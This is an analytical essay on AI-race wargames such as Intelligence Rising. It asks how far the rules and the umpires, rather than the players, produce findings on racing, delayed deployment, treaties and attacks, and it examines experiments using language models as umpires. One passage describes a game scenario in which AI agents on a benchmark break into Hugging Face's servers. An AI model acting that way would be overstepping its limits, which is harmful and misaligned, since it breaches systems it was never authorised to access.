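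The players decided how to use those actions. Even when companies were pursuing RTAI or automating jobs on a large scale, some government players were still working on misinformation and data governance. Sometimes a government took strong action on safety early and then turned to other goals. No rule required either choice. The rules put governments behind at the start, but the players' choices seem to be part of the reason governments rarely caught up.

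Falling stability has a similar mixture of causes. Global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and, in the study's example, drops to 2 or 3 by turn four. Gruetzemacher and colleagues put this down mainly to unaddressed concerns and to hostile actions between the United States and China. They don't give the cost of each concern, but a simple version of the rule would be:

stability lost per turn = points per concern × (new concerns − concerns resolved)

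Suppose that stability starts at 7, three concerns appear each turn, and each unresolved concern lowers stability by one point. The two governments have four actions in total, use two on concerns, and succeed 70% of the time. They resolve 1.4 concerns per turn on average, so stability falls by 1.6 per turn and reaches 2.2 after three turns. If the designers had set the penalty at half a point, the same play would leave stability at 4.6. If the governments had used all four actions on concerns under the original rule, it would be 6.4. The players can therefore prevent most of the fall, but the designers chose how much each unresolved concern lowers stability.

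### Company takeovers in China and the United States

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that complete nationalisation of AI companies was acceptable in China but not in the West, often to China's advantage. Facilitators required extra dice rolls for Congress and the courts only for American takeovers, which explains at least part of this result.

People playing China and its technology company spent most of their turns planning together around the same table, although nobody had told them to and the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. The players chose to do this, so it is better evidence about them than the success rate of takeovers is. However, most participants came from Europe and North America, so it shows how people from those regions imagine a Chinese company treats its government.

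Other findings depend on the same rule. The facilitators observed that China was generally more successful at organising itself to develop safe RTAI, largely because its companies were the easiest to nationalise. Over the years the facilitators also became more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. This was partly because the people playing China tended to prioritise safety, which was their own choice. But if the facilitators had dropped the extra American rolls, the United States would have brought its companies under control more often, and China's advantage would have shrunk even if every player had made the same choices.

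### Several teams reaching RTAI together

Two or more teams often developed RTAI on the final turn. A turn lasts two years, so two companies that finish almost two years apart can appear to finish together. With one-month turns, the same race might have had a clear winner.

The dice also make it likely that several teams reach RTAI on the same turn. Suppose three teams are one level short, and each has a 70% chance of reaching it on the final turn. The chance that at least two succeed is 78%, and the chance that exactly one does is 19%. For this to happen, the players only need to assign their researchers to the next technology.

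Facilitators can also narrow the gap between teams. In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, several companies pursue RTAI after a breakthrough becomes public. Sometimes one of the teams had made the breakthrough earlier, and sometimes the facilitator introduced it as an independent discovery. The close finish is partly the players' doing if a team chose to publish its research, but a facilitator who announced the discovery removed much of the leader's advantage.

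### Broken treaties

In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop RTAI jointly, usually at least one team defected. After the teams sign such an agreement, the facilitator asks each one in secret whether it will comply or try to defect.

That finding is weaker than it may appear. If four teams sign and each has an 80% chance of complying, there is a 59% chance that at least one defects, so most treaties would fail even though most teams keep their word. The secret question may also encourage cheating by suggesting it to teams that hadn't thought of it. Players still choose whether to cheat, but they can do it with a single word, whereas an official would have to find staff and money for a secret project and persuade other people to keep quiet.

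### What the victory conditions contributed

The players' slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, list two ways to win. A team can develop RTAI safely, or it can keep one of its powers or its budget 3 points above the next highest for a full turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that states often tried to accumulate soft, hard or cyber power because each was a way to win.

The first condition also gives rivals a reason to attack. A team that leads by exactly 3 must keep that lead for two simulated years to win, and a rival can prevent the win by removing a single point. Even a peaceful player might see such an attack as ordinary defence.

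In quite a few games, the team or bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from reaching RTAI. The facilitators say the games have made them much more worried about military conflict over AI. They reason that a state about to lose the race may see its rival's RTAI as a threat to its existence, and some players may well have attacked for that reason. But a team could also attack just to improve its chance of winning. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game "implicitly" zero-sum, meaning one team's gain is in effect another's loss, although this isn't written in the rules.

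Suppose that if the runner-up does nothing, the leader has an 80% chance of developing safe RTAI, and otherwise everybody loses. An attack gives the runner-up an 8% chance of winning but lowers the total chance of a good ending to 40%. The runner-up's expected score depends on what second place is worth:

| Value of a good ending that another team wins | Runner-up waits | Runner-up attacks |
|---|---|---|
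| Nothing | 0 | 0.08 |
| Half a win | 0.40 | 0.24 |

A team that cares only about winning should attack, even though attacking raises the chance of a bad ending from 20% to 40%, and then by another 20 points. But a team should wait if it values living safely after someone else wins half as much as winning itself. The slides give no reward for second place, so players have to decide what it is worth based on their role or their own conscience.

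The victory conditions don't explain all the racing, because the players whom Avin and colleagues observed were already pursuing ever more advanced technologies before the designers formalised those conditions. Another part of the design may have encouraged this, such as a technology tree in which every step unlocked something new, but the players' own ambition or curiosity is a good candidate.

Players frequently objected to the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future, even though the rules make a large enough lead in budget a way to win. Because this objection contradicted the rules, it almost certainly came from the players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think it could reflect sound judgement about markets or a failure to imagine extreme outcomes, and they point out that the East India Company once held that sort of dominance.

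### Why did nobody delay deployment?

No team that was ready to deploy RTAI delayed because of imminent safety concerns, and of all the study's findings, this one looks most like it came from the players. Facilitators explicitly offered the option to delay in almost all games, so players can't simply have overlooked it. Many of them knew about AI safety, and people playing companies had often spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was.

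The rules still affected whether a team gained or lost by delaying. Suppose a team thinks its system has a 60% chance of being safe, and that another turn of safety work would raise this to 90%. If no rival can deploy in the meantime, waiting raises the team's chance of winning from 60% to 90%. If there is a 50% chance that a rival deploys first and wins, waiting lowers it to 45%. The team should wait only if it thinks the chance of a rival winning first is below one in three. Several teams often reached RTAI on the same turn, so many players probably feared a higher risk than that. If the session is about to end, a team that waits cannot win with RTAI, because it has no later turn in which to deploy.

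Players may have had other reasons for deploying. Somebody playing a chief executive might have thought a real one would deploy, while privately considering it a terrible decision. Others may have wanted to see the dice roll after four hours of play. The first motive would make the finding a prediction about companies by fairly well-informed people, while the second would only show how people behave in games. Facilitators could find out by asking each team for its reasons before rolling.

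This finding is consistent with the games in which players paused before reaching AGI or comprehensive AI services. Those players stopped before anybody had a finished system, which left time to check that the technology was safe. A team holding finished RTAI on the last turn has already done the research and has no turns left. So players in this game do sometimes slow down, but nobody did at the last step.

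### Why more games don't test the rules

Forty-three games are a good deal of evidence about what players do under these rules. If facilitators had offered a delay in 40 independent games and every team had refused, then probably no more than about 7% of such teams would accept one. The real figure is less certain, because many players came from the same social circles and the study doesn't report how many teams faced the choice. More games with more varied players would help with both problems.

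Playing more games would give a more precise estimate of the results the rules produce, but it wouldn't show whether the rules are right. In reality, Congress and the courts might block most takeovers of AI companies, or they might allow nearly all of them. The facilitator adds the same extra rolls in either case, so the share of takeovers that fail in the game would be about the same in both, whether it is played 43 times or 4,300. That share is therefore not evidence of what Congress and the courts would do.

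Players can supply outside evidence when they object to a ruling. If several constitutional lawyers complained that American takeovers were too difficult, their knowledge of the law would give the designers a reason to change the rule. But the lawyers could have provided that reason without playing.

In 2023 the designers changed the rules by adding a "policy tree" that reflected recent research on how to govern advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left those games out of the study, which kept the remaining ones comparable. But comparing games with and without the tree could have tested one of their explanations for late government action, which is that players struggle to think of inventive policies. If governments still fell behind with a set of policies in front of them, a lack of ideas wouldn't be the main cause.

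### The designers' side

CSER says the game is meant to make RTAI and its risks feel more plausible, teach lessons from research on AI governance, and study how people think about these problems. The designers never presented it chiefly as an experiment. For the first two purposes, it makes sense to build the lesson into the rules. The plane in a flight simulator stalls when the pilot climbs too steeply because a programmer made it do so, but the pilot still learns something true about flying.

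Like a flight simulator, a game's rules can contain real expertise. American presidents do face Congress and the courts, for example. Gruetzemacher and colleagues support the idea that governments react late by citing cars, where regulation took roughly a century to bring deaths down to their lowest level, and social media, which went unregulated for over a decade. These precedents are decent evidence that governments will be slow with AI, but they predate the games and would be just as strong if the governments in all 43 games had acted early. The comparison with a flight simulator also doesn't extend to RTAI, because engineers have measured real stalls but nobody has measured a race to RTAI.

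Gruetzemacher and colleagues are fairly open about their study's limits. They acknowledge their overlapping roles and mention that the three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They also ask other teams to develop and run their own games so that people can compare the lessons. But they draw recommendations for policymakers from the games without separating those that players' behaviour supports from those that follow from the design, and readers can easily miss the difference. Axios reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition, but the games give little support to that alarm because they are designed so that companies race ahead by default.

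### How to separate rules from choices

The most direct test is to change one rule and keep everything else the same. Organisers could remove the extra American rolls, halve the penalty for concerns or reward second place. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, by RAND researchers Niblack and Kanter (1990), describes a crisis game designed for this kind of work. The researchers could change the values of key variables and "rerun" the game, and they had a system for recording play for later analysis.

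Testing a rule change with full games would be slow. Suppose the change raises the share of games in which the runner-up attacks from 40% to 60%. Researchers would need about 95 games under each version of the rules to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level. If they ran games as often as the study ran its 43, that would take about 17 years.

A single decision is much easier to test than a full game. Researchers could start small teams in the endgame with a finished system that has a 60% chance of being safe. They could tell half the teams that this was the last turn and the other half that two turns remained. If teams in the second group often waited, the game's approaching end would explain much of the refusal to delay. If they still deployed, the players' preferences would be a more likely cause. The teams wouldn't have spent four hours building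 the system, so they might find it easier to wait than players in a full game would.

AI players could make it practical to run large numbers of full games. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players controlled two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. Organisers could run a game like that many times with and without a given rule to see how much it affects the outcome, though language models may respond to the rule differently from ministers or chief executives.

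The designers could also run their rules with players who choose at random, once someone had written down how the facilitator rules on each kind of move. If stability still fell to 2 or 3 by turn four, the rules would be enough to explain the fall, without a theory about short-sighted governments. If it stayed near 7, the players' choices would matter more.

Games with different rules provide another check. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a participant forward 1 step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away, but exposed them to more private risk. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a constant chance of ending after each one, so nobody could plan for a known last round.

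Participants who were ahead tended to make fewer unsafe choices, while those falling behind had a continuing incentive to make them. The experiment and an accompanying model suggest that a taste for risk alone doesn't explain the unsafe choices, and that early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all matter. This gives some independent support to the idea that people become more reckless when losing an AI race. It gives less support to the finding about attacks, since participants could only choose between safe and unsafe development of their own technology and couldn't attack the leader. The researchers also chose the payoffs, including the extra half step that made unsafe development a way to catch up.

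## How much do results change when the umpire changes?

A designer can test a written rule by changing it and playing again. Testing an umpire's judgement this way is harder, because a different ruling on the first turn leads to different moves on the second, and the two games soon have little in common. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, avoided this problem by changing only the umpire. Epstein, who founded the Long Game Project, took 378 recorded moves from nine games, kept the original die rolls, and had language models rule on the moves again.

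### Ruling on the same moves twice

The games are about an AI incident, not a race. In July 2026, AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the players deal with what investigators can prove afterwards. They play seven roles, including the AI company, a regulator and the next generation of agents, and follow a fixed script of 42 moves over six one-month turns. The game's three versions differ in the kind of evidence the characters accept, and Epstein used three sets of die rolls for each version.

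Each move comes with the player's own estimate of its chance of success and some arguments for and against. Under the game's published rules, these set the odds on a 20-sided die:

target = (100 − stated chance in %) / 5 + 1

the move succeeds if roll + bonus ≥ target

The bonus is the number of arguments for the move minus the number against, up to 3 either way, plus an adjustment for the player's resources.

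In Epstein's example, a player gives a move a 60% chance, so the target is 9. The die shows 10 and a bonus of 2 brings the total to 12, so the move succeeds. Epstein then gave the same move and roll to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, acting as a free umpire. It set the target at 12 and added no bonus, so the move failed.

Under the rules, the move had a 70% chance, since any roll of 7 or more would succeed, and Gemini had given it 45%. The two rulings lead to different outcomes only if the die shows 7 to 11, which happens a quarter of the time. In general, the chance that two rulings lead to different outcomes on the same roll equals the gap between their odds. If two umpires differ on a tenth of outcomes, their odds are probably about 10 percentage points apart on average.

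Epstein compared four methods of adjudication. Rigid adjudication used the formula, semi-rigid umpires could adjust it, and free umpires treated the player's estimate as one more claim. The fourth method used the median odds from a panel of four models from different developers, each ruling separately as a free umpire. The single umpires were Gemini and Anthropic's Opus 5.

### The noise floor

Before comparing two umpires, researchers need to know how often each one disagrees with itself. Epstein had both models rule on the moves again and counted the outcomes that changed. This share is the noise floor:

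| Umpire | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Under free adjudication, the noise floor was 13.0 percentage points higher for Opus (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 16.4) and 7.4 points higher for Gemini (3.4 to 11.6). It was higher in all nine games for Opus and in six for Gemini, which tied in the other three.

Some difference was inevitable, because an umpire who starts from a formula has less room to vary. But sticking to the formula doesn't fully explain the semi-rigid umpires' consistency. Given the same instructions, Gemini kept the formula's target in 93% of its semi-rigid rulings and Opus in only 16%. Opus was still more consistent, apparently because it made much the same adjustments each time.

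Replacing Opus with Gemini changed 7.7% of outcomes under semi-rigid adjudication and 17.5% under free adjudication. Much of this would happen even if the two umpires had identical tendencies, because they would still disagree about as often as each disagrees with itself, which averages 4.4% under semi-rigid adjudication and 14.7% under free adjudication. That leaves only about 3 points that the change of model could explain under either method, and nine games are too few to be sure that even this difference is real.

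If umpires are the dominant players that Downes-Martin describes, much of Opus and Gemini's influence was random. An analyst who looked only for their consistent biases would have missed most of the changes. But the two models were trained on much of the same text, so they may share biases that swapping one for the other can't reveal. Two human facilitators who disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe could differ far more than the models did.

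### The same total, different winners

Replacing the formula with the panel changed the outcomes of 40 of the 378 moves, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the number of successes rose only from 271 (72%) to 279 (74%). Anyone who checked the umpires for bias by comparing their success rates would find nothing wrong.

In an AI race game, one umpire might rule that China steals Alphabet's model and a safety treaty collapses, while another rules that the theft fails and the treaty survives. Both umpires have recorded one success and one failure, but the first group of players will spend the next turn in a tighter race, and the second will spend it negotiating inspections.

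Average odds also hide the changes, because the method and the model affected which moves succeeded without making umpires much more generous overall. Epstein divided the variation in the odds among its possible sources and found that the method accounted for 0.2%, the model for 1.0%, and particular combinations of the two for 5.6%. The move accounted for 34%. The other 59% had no identified source, though some of it is noise in the umpires' rulings.

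An umpire can announce much higher targets without being stricter if it also gives larger bonuses. As a free umpire, Opus set an average target of 11.7 with a bonus of 7.2 when it ran inside a program for AI agents, and 7.4 with a bonus of 2.7 when it received plain requests. The odds were almost the same, because subtracting the bonus leaves 4.4 in the first case and 4.7 in the second.

Contrary to Epstein's prediction, the rulings on which the panel members' odds differed most weren't the ones that departed most often from the formula's outcome. The panel changed 9.1% of outcomes where its members were closest together and 10.5% where they were furthest apart. Members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings, and the lowest confidence any member reported was 56%. A wide spread of odds might still predict that a panel would rule differently if run again, but Epstein didn't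 run the panel twice.

### Load-bearing rulings

A changed ruling affects a game's conclusions only if one of them depends on it. The Long Game Project had published four findings from this exercise. Epstein traced each one back to its load-bearing rulings, the ones on which it depended, and then worked out how often it would have appeared under each AI umpire, including the second runs:

| Finding | Load-bearing rulings | Games, published rules | Games, AI umpires |
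|---|---|---|---|
| The characters adopt a condition on releasing future agents | 190 | 9 of 9 | 8 to 9 |
| The AI company opens part of the incident to outside investigators | 76 | 3 of 9 | 2 to 3 |
| The next generation of agents takes up its predecessors' work | 15 | 6 of 9 | 6 to 9 |
| The investigators name a weakness they share with the sceptics | 11 | 8 of 9 | 7 to 8 |

The first finding appears when a running score passes a threshold, and about 21 rulings per game feed into that score. Suppose that each success adds a point, a game has 15 successes, and the finding needs 10. A free umpire who rules again might change three outcomes. Even if all three changed from success to failure, the score would be 12 and the finding would stand. With only 11 successes, two such changes would overturn it. A finding based on many rulings is therefore safe only if the score also clears the threshold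 by some margin. In the experiment, the finding appeared in all nine games on every umpire's first run, but it disappeared from one game in a single second run with Gemini as a free umpire.

The third finding depends on one particular move succeeding. If each of nine games depended on a single ruling, and a second run changed 15% of outcomes, the finding would have a 77% chance of changing in at least one game. With a 3% noise floor, the chance would be 24%. Epstein's second runs changed the number of games showing the finding every time, with both models and both methods. At least part of the apparent upward trend in the first runs was noise. Every change in those runs was upwards from the published six games, and the panel's count was nine, which suggested that the published rules had understated the finding, but three of the four second runs gave a lower count than the same umpire's first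 run.

Epstein concludes that a finding based on one graded item reflects the grader, while one based on hundreds can hold even if a new grader changes a tenth of the rulings. The fourth finding doesn't fit this very well, since it had the fewest load-bearing rulings but never changed by more than one game. The odds also matter, because a move that succeeds on almost any roll will succeed under most umpires. Epstein offers the rule as a hypothesis drawn from four findings, and a count of load-bearing rulings seems best used as a warning.

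Some findings from Intelligence Rising would hold up better than others under a different umpire. Whether a particular game ends well can depend on one safety check. The fall in global stability depends on a long series of rulings about concerns and attacks. The finding that no team delayed deploying RTAI depends on rulings only indirectly, because earlier rulings helped determine which teams ever faced that choice.

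### What the experiment can't show

All 378 moves come from one exercise, and the same moves recur with different die rolls, so they provide less evidence than 378 unrelated moves would. The players also can't react when an outcome changes. With seven moves a turn and a 15% chance of a change in each, there is a 68% chance that at least one outcome differs in the first turn. Real players would respond to that difference, and the umpire would then rule on new moves. Two complete games would probably diverge much further than Epstein's figures suggest.

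The umpires had less information than a human umpire normally would. They received the scenario, the move, the player's resources and their own earlier rulings, but not the full state of the game. Their rulings might vary less if they had more information.

No correct answers exist for these moves, so the experiment measures only how much the rulings vary, which isn't enough to judge an umpire. The formula, for example, gives the same result every time, but it uses whatever odds the player claims. A player who claims a 90% chance gets a target of 3, and players in a live game would soon learn to exaggerate. A free umpire might catch the exaggeration, yet give rulings that vary much more when the same move is judged again.

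Epstein was also auditing the Long Game Project's software, and says that the consultancy could profit from wider use of these methods. The software isn't public, though the rulings are available on request. Epstein didn't record the models' exact versions or settings. The second runs came six weeks after the first, so the noise floor may include the effects of changes that developers made to their models in between.

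### Language models as judges elsewhere

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested whether language models repeat their verdicts when they grade ordinary answers, by having 14 models judge several times which of two answers was better. A single run by Gemini 3.1 Pro matched its majority verdict 98.9% of the time, whereas as a free umpire it changed 13.5% of outcomes. The difference between the tasks may explain much of this gap. A judge who thinks one answer is clearly better can change its mind slightly and still choose the same one. If an umpire's odds move from 70% to 55%, it still thinks the move will probably succeed, but that shift will change the outcome of the die roll 15% of the time.

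Consistency also varies with what the model is judging. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable model on one benchmark gave the same judgement in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Models that rated summaries were fairly consistent about coherence but much less so about fluency. An umpire could similarly rule far more consistently on cyberattacks than on treaties, and a single noise floor for the whole game would hide the difference.

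A model that judges consistently can still judge badly. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was the most consistent of the 14 models in *Reliability without Validity*, but swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of items in one set of questions and 37% in another. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two other small models. One repeated its exact scores 97.3% of the time and the other 92.3%, but the more consistent model agreed less with human ratings.

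Noise is fairly easy to reduce when the umpire is a program. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses the rate at which a judge changes its verdicts to recommend a number of trials. In a game, the umpire could rule on each move four times and use the average odds. If the errors were independent, this would roughly halve the noise floor, from 15% to 7 or 8%. Averaging would not reduce a bias that all four rulings shared.

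Evidence from language models that umpire whole games is weaker, because few people have isolated the umpire's effect. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Snow Globe ran a crisis between two fictional countries 20 times with hawkish leaders on both sides. The scenario and instructions were the same each time, and 14 of the runs ended in armed conflict. But language models also played the leaders, so nobody can tell how much of the variation came from the umpire. The umpire's prompt also told it to "include unexpected consequences", which presumably affected how often the crisis escalated.

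Teachers at the US Army War College have used commercial chatbots to help umpire a student game about a war over Taiwan. *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield, 2025) reports that the teachers at first gave the model no criteria for recommending an outcome, so it used its own, such as how well each plan balanced risk against decisiveness. The teachers decided the results of large battles themselves, corrected details the model made up, and sometimes altered outcomes so that students would face a particular problem. Different classes used different chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Two classes with the same plan could have received different rulings, but the teachers didn't test this.

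### Do human umpires agree?

Nobody appears to have published a replay of an AI race game under different human umpires. Intelligence Rising's three facilitators ran dozens of games between them, but with different players each time, so differences in their results could come from the players as well as the umpires.

Military wargamers think that umpires differ. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises a Naval War College meeting on adjudication. Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication in the college's games, said that experts who rule from judgement still apply rules, but ones they have built from their own experience, which can vary dramatically. He described "SME-on-SME violence" (SME means subject-matter expert), in which players and umpires each become convinced that the other side doesn't understand how the war would go. Neither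 side can settle the argument by pointing to experience, because hardly anyone has fought such a war.

Time pressure probably adds to the noise. According to Pellegrino, a game with two moves a day leaves about two hours for adjudication, and sorting the orders can take a third of that time. In one large game, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move.

When umpires rule together, the record may not show their disagreements. At the same meeting, Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA, a research organisation that designs wargames for the US military, said that experts debate and eventually compromise on a plausible outcome. He thought that more experts, with more knowledge, justified more confidence in the result. But if one expert gives a treaty a 20% chance and another gives it 80%, a compromise at 50% looks the same in the record as if both had thought 50%. Jeff Appleget of the Naval Postgraduate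 School warned that a panel that is slow to agree can throw a game far off schedule, and recommended trying out the panel beforehand. None of the speakers gave figures for how often umpires disagree.

The research literature offers little more. In *On Benchmarking and Validation in Wargames*, Wilden, Nasim and colleagues searched for papers on adjudication and benchmarking published between 2012 and 2022. They kept only 14 and found no common method for assessing games.

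The closest measurement comes from a slightly different task. In *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models* (Goerger, McGinnis and Darken, 2004), 182 American infantry officers watched the same simulated soldiers fight in a town and rated their performance. The officers' answers were inconsistent with one another on 50 of 159 items, or 31%. Their ratings of the soldiers' individual skills also varied with the answer format. Average scores were 0.82 and 0.92 out of 1 in the two groups that could answer only pass or fail, but between 0.48 and 0.67 in the four groups that used graded scales. These officers had similar training and were judging something they knew well. Umpires in an AI race game have more varied backgrounds and no experience of the events they rule on, so they might well disagree more.

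Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the moves without seeing the models' rulings. A sample of that size would give only a rough estimate of how often they disagree. If the two differed on six outcomes, or 15%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%. Comparing their odds would reveal more than comparing outcomes, because a gap between 45% and 70% always shows in the odds but changes the outcome on only one roll in four.

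## How can the hidden rules be written down?

Few umpires could recite the rule they apply, but any umpire can put odds on a particular move. If organisers collect enough of those odds, with the reasons for them, they can write down an approximate version of the transition rule F. The procedure has three steps:

1. Before play, the umpires separately state odds for a set of test moves.
2. During play, somebody logs each ruling with its odds, its reason and the main assumption behind it.
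3. Afterwards, players and outsiders challenge the log, and an analyst fits a simple rule to it.

Wargamers already use most of the tools this requires, though no AI race game with human umpires appears to have published such a log.

### Test moves

A test move describes a position and a move in a few lines. In one, a team deploys RTAI with all six safety technologies after a full turn of testing. The organiser then changes one detail at a time, such as cutting the six technologies to three or having the team skip the tests. If an umpire's odds of safety fall from 80% to 65% when the team skips the tests, then testing adds 15 points to that umpire's odds. Changing both details at once would be quicker, but nobody could tell which change had moved the odds. A few moves should appear twice under different names, to show how much each umpire's odds vary when nothing has changed.

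*Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (Mouat, 2020) describes a good way to collect the odds. Mouat, a British officer who has run matrix games since 1988, gives each participant a set of probability cards. Everyone picks a card without discussion, then all reveal their cards at once. The facilitator takes the median or the most common answer, and the group quickly discusses any extreme ones. Mouat wants silence at the start because groups estimate best when members think independently, and too much talk can make them less accurate. Players can take part, but competitive ones may end up "voting for themselves", so it is safer to leave the test moves to the umpires.

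Odds need careful wording. In the slides *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, Mouat asks anyone who calls an event "impossible" to give a percentage. The slides note that English has no adjective that most people take to mean a 30% chance. Organisers should also phrase every question the same way, since people perceive a 70% chance of success differently from a 30% chance of failure. Mouat's cards run only from 10% to 90%, which is too narrow for safety checks. Written percentages are better here, because an umpire who thinks a system is 99% safe would have to play the 90% card, raising the risk from 1% to 10%.

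Umpires who think in targets and bonuses should convert them to odds before anyone combines them across the panel, because a higher target may come with a larger bonus. Epstein at first took the panel's median target and median bonus separately, which gave a different result from the median of the odds on 307 of the 378 moves.

The organisers should record the spread of the umpires' odds as well as the median. According to Epstein, a later edition of Mouat's guide treats the spread in an analytical game as an insight in itself. The spread shows where experts disagree, although it did not identify the fragile rulings in Epstein's experiment. Three umpires who give odds of 60, 70 and 75% have the same median as three who give 20, 70 and 95%, but in the second case a rule based on the median would represent only one of the three. The organisers could instead write an optimist's rule and a pessimist's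 rule, and play the game under each.

One precedent is RAND's *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986). Davis and his colleagues started from an imprecise "image" of how Soviet or American leaders make decisions and turned it into a computer program that could explain its choices. They also defined alternative images, so that analysts didn't have to settle on one theory of how Soviet leaders decide.

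### The log

In an essay that Weuve and colleagues include, Rubel proposes keeping track of assumptions as a remedy for the hand wave. The game director has to insist that umpires do this. Analysts can then trace an outcome back to the assumptions behind it and decide whether it supports a conclusion. Umpires should write down the odds before the roll, because afterwards they may remember a success as more likely than they had thought. One assumption per ruling is usually enough, provided it is the one that would change the odds most if it were false.

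In a sample record with invented numbers, the written rule for a safety check gives a system a 20% chance of being safe, plus 10 percentage points for each safety technology.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Move | On turn six, the American and Chinese teams deploy an RTAI system that they built together, with all six safety technologies |
| Odds under the written rule | 80% |
| Umpires' separate odds | 60%, 70% and 75% (median 70%, spread 15 points) |
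| Reason for the difference | The teams merged their software in a hurry, which probably introduced errors |
| Main assumption | Safety tests that worked on weaker systems also work on this one |
| If the teams had built two separate systems at 80% each and one failed, odds for the other | 40% |
| Belief about the world, or a need of the game? | Belief; an hour of play remained |
| Roll | 46 on a 100-sided die, with 70 or less counting as safe |
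| What the players heard | The odds and the result |
| Finding that depends on it | Joint development led to a good ending |

Recording the roll lets anyone see whether a disagreement between umpires affected the outcome. A roll of 46 is safe under all three umpires' odds. A roll of 65 would have ended the game in disaster under the most pessimistic umpire's odds, but not under the other two umpires' odds.

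The umpire should usually tell the players the reason too, if their characters could have learned it. Rubel points out that umpires who are short of time often leave players to guess why their forces did badly. The players then make worse decisions because the umpire left out the explanation, and analysts can easily mistake their confusion for the ordinary confusion of war.

Changing umpires during a game can show how much of the rule depends on the umpire. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (2023) recommends rotation, as Epstein notes. For small groups, Mouat suggests that the players take turns as facilitator, and finds this works better than people might imagine. But the second umpire rules on later moves in a different situation, so a change in the odds may not be due to the umpire. The comparison is better if the resting umpire writes down odds for some of the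 same moves, without seeing the active umpire's. Rotation can also make the game harder for the players, who may have to learn a new transition rule halfway through.

### Challenging the log and fitting a rule

After the game, players can object to particular entries, and an objection should include the odds the player would have set. Players who know a subject well may catch errors the umpires missed. But they also know how the game ended, and Mouat warns in his slides about the player who thinks "I lost; therefore, the game is bad!" Outsiders can avoid this problem by reading each position and move, stating their own odds, and only then looking at the umpire's odds and the roll.

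Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend an independent review board with authority to examine a game's assumptions and adjudication. They cite research that found the same three conditions in nearly every case of scientific fraud: the culprits thought they already knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and nobody expected a second experiment to give exactly the same result. Downes-Martin and colleagues think all three clearly apply to wargames too, but add that this doesn't prove anyone is cheating.

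An analyst can then look for a short rule that reproduces the logged odds. For safety checks it might be:

chance of safety = 20% + 10 points × safety technologies − 15 points if the team skipped the tests

The analyst should fit the rule to some of the rulings and test it on the rest. Suppose its predictions for ten new moves are off from the umpire's odds by 8 points on average, while guessing the umpire's usual odds every time is off by 19. In that case, the rule has captured a good part of how this umpire thinks. If the umpire's own odds typically differ by 10 points when the same test move comes up twice, no rule could do much better.

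Each number in the rule also needs a source and a date. The RAND program was a written rule, yet its figure for night flying was forgotten while programmers kept updating other parts of it.

### An adjudication statement

Epstein proposes that anyone who uses an AI judge should publish a short statement of how it ruled. The statement has eight items, and most need only small changes for a game with human umpires:

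| Epstein's item | In a game with human umpires |
|---|---|
| Method | Which rulings follow fixed rules, how far umpires may depart from them, and whether they may answer "not sure" |
| The judge and its settings | Who umpired, what they know, whether they designed the game, and how long they had for each ruling |
| Rubric and order of items | The rules and instructions the umpires received, and the order in which they took the moves |
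| Agreement between judges | The spread of odds on the test moves, and how many outcomes a second umpire would have changed |
| The judge's share of the score | How much of the ending depends on judgement |
| Human audit | Who reviewed the log, how many rulings they checked, and how often they disagreed |
| Load-bearing count | How many rulings each finding depends on |
| Noise floor | How many outcomes would change if the same umpire ruled again |

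The fifth item needs the most thought. Epstein suggests leaving everything that a program can check to fixed rules and stating how much of the final score the judge controls. If that is 15%, a different judge can move an ordinary score by at most 15%. An AI race game seldom has such a limit. Fixed rules might settle budgets, research and hiring and leave the umpire only one ruling in fifty, but if that ruling is the safety check, it can decide the whole ending.

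A statement like this is useful even with gaps. Epstein filled one in for the experiment on AI umpires and entered "None" for the human audit. For Intelligence Rising, the published study covers much of the second item, since it describes the facilitators and their part in designing the game. It gives no figures for agreement between facilitators or for the noise floor.

### Varying a written rule

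Once a rule is on paper, anyone can change a number and see how a finding changes. Suppose the American and Chinese teams can build one RTAI system together, with a 70% chance of being safe, or one each, with an 80% chance for each system. One unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If the two systems' risks are independent, both are safe 64% of the time, so the joint project is the better choice. Separate projects are better if a shared cause decides both results, because both systems are then safe 80% of the time.

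Let w be the weight on the shared cause, from 0 for fully independent risks to 1 for fully shared ones. Then:

chance that both systems are safe = 0.8w + 0.64(1 − w) = 0.64 + 0.16w

This equals the joint project's 70% when w is 0.06 / 0.16, or 0.375. The teams should merge if w is lower than that and stay apart if it is higher. An umpire who rolls separate dice for each team has set w to 0, probably without considering any other value, and players may believe that the game showed the benefits of merging.

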